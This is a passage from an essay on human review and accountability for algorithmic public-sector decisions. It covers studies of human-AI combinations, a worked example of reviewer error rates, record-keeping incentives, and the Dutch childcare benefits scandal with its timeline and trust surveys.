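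Newer evidence is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But when people alone were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that reviewers can add their own errors and biases, and that a badly designed role gives them responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

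The best evidence for review comes from a system in use. Allegheny County's child welfare service uses an algorithm to score reports of possible neglect or abuse, and for a time a technical fault made it show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. These staff had other information about the families. The housing official would struggle to spot an error if she saw only the software's income figure.

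A reviewer can also catch mistakes and still leave more of them than she found. Suppose, with invented figures, that the housing algorithm refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. An official corrects 30 of these but also overturns 2% of the 900 correct refusals, which adds 18 mistakes:

100 − 30 + 18 = 88

If the reviewer overturns 5% of the 900 correct refusals, she adds 45 mistakes to the 70 wrongful refusals she misses, for a total of 115. Either way, she overturns 30 of the 100 wrongful refusals. A wrongly refused claimant who assumes that the review would have caught an error is therefore wrong in 70 cases out of 100.

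A reviewer is also hard to judge from outside. The more accurate official overturns 48 refusals and the less accurate one 75, so an agency that published only this number would make the worse reviewer look like the stronger safeguard. To know whether to trust the review, the public would need someone independent to recheck a sample of cases and report how many errors the official had missed. In the US inventory, fewer than one in five high-impact uses reported even an established training programme for the people who operate the system.

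Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

This would give people better grounds for confidence than a reviewer's presence does, but it is mostly a control in advance, so someone would still have to check later whether the agency's evidence held up. Dutch justice inspectors did this kind of check in February 2026, when they criticised the probation service for using algorithms full of errors to assess the risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). The inspection is good evidence that the service answers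 to someone, but a reader could easily remember only the errors.

### Records that change the work

Inspectors and courts need records of what an agency did, but keeping these records can change the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on the computer scientist Philip Agre's theory of what happens when organisations track work by computer. Organisations first divide the work into units that a computer can record, then rearrange it to fit those units, and workers start to act with the record in mind.

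The researchers surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that outside bodies' demands could conflict with the organisation's own, and that some employees resisted. One of their examples is software that monitors staff by how often they swipe into the office. Documenting how the software works may help hold the employer to account, but it also lets employees see which number to improve.

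In the housing agency, the official might have to select a reason each time she confirms or overturns a refusal. If overturning requires a written explanation and confirming takes only a click, she has an incentive to confirm. The file would then show a completed review of every case, which would reassure an auditor who looked only at the file. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same effort for both choices, or by occasionally watching officials at work. Records can also invade the privacy of officials and claimants.

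### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how the public can learn about oversight when it fails. For years, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it selected applications for checks using an algorithm that raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch nationality.

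The safeguards tested in the experiments existed. Officials reviewed the applications that the algorithm selected, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why a score was high. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rules until October 2019. The public found out in stages:

| Date | What the public learned |
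| --- | --- |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families. |
| 2018–2019 | Journalists showed that the problem was much larger. |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee described an unprecedented injustice. |
| January 2021 | The government resigned. |
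| December 2021 | The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. |

Nearly every forum that Bovens lists eventually took part, and the government resigned, which is a more serious consequence than most accountability processes have. A Dutch citizen could reasonably conclude that even ministers have to answer for such decisions, while a parent who had spent years losing appeals could reasonably conclude that nobody had to answer when it mattered. If a survey asked both whether the tax authority is accountable, the average would hide this disagreement.

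The available figures measure trust. The consultancy KPMG surveys Dutch people about algorithms every year. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* reports that the survey for 2023 found trust had been falling steadily as people became more familiar with algorithms. The article lists the affair among the causes, along with a later scandal over the policing of student grants. According to Computable, trust rose the next year while familiarity kept growing, but its score of 5.3 was still a failing mark on the Dutch ten-point scale. Familiarity therefore doesn't always lower trust, and neither survey can isolate the effect of the affair.

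Better data on the tax authority would solve only part of the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that trust in it fell by 10 points between 2019 and 2021, while trust in other public bodies fell by 4. If trust in the tax authority would also have fallen by 4 without the affair, the affair might explain the other 6 points. But people learned about the algorithm, the harm, the failed appeals and the successful investigations at about the same time. The harm could have lowered trust by 9 points while the fact that someone finally had to answer for it raised trust by 3, and no national survey could separate the two effects.

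The effects of registers and laws are also hard to isolate, because governments may introduce them in response to a scandal or because they were already more open. Dutch municipalities have joined the national register at different times, so researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing residents' views in places that had just joined with those in places that were about to. Because the AI Act has been postponed, researchers also have until December 2027 to ask people who have received automated decisions whether anyone would have to answer for a mistake. They could then ask other recipients the same question once the notices begin to arrive.
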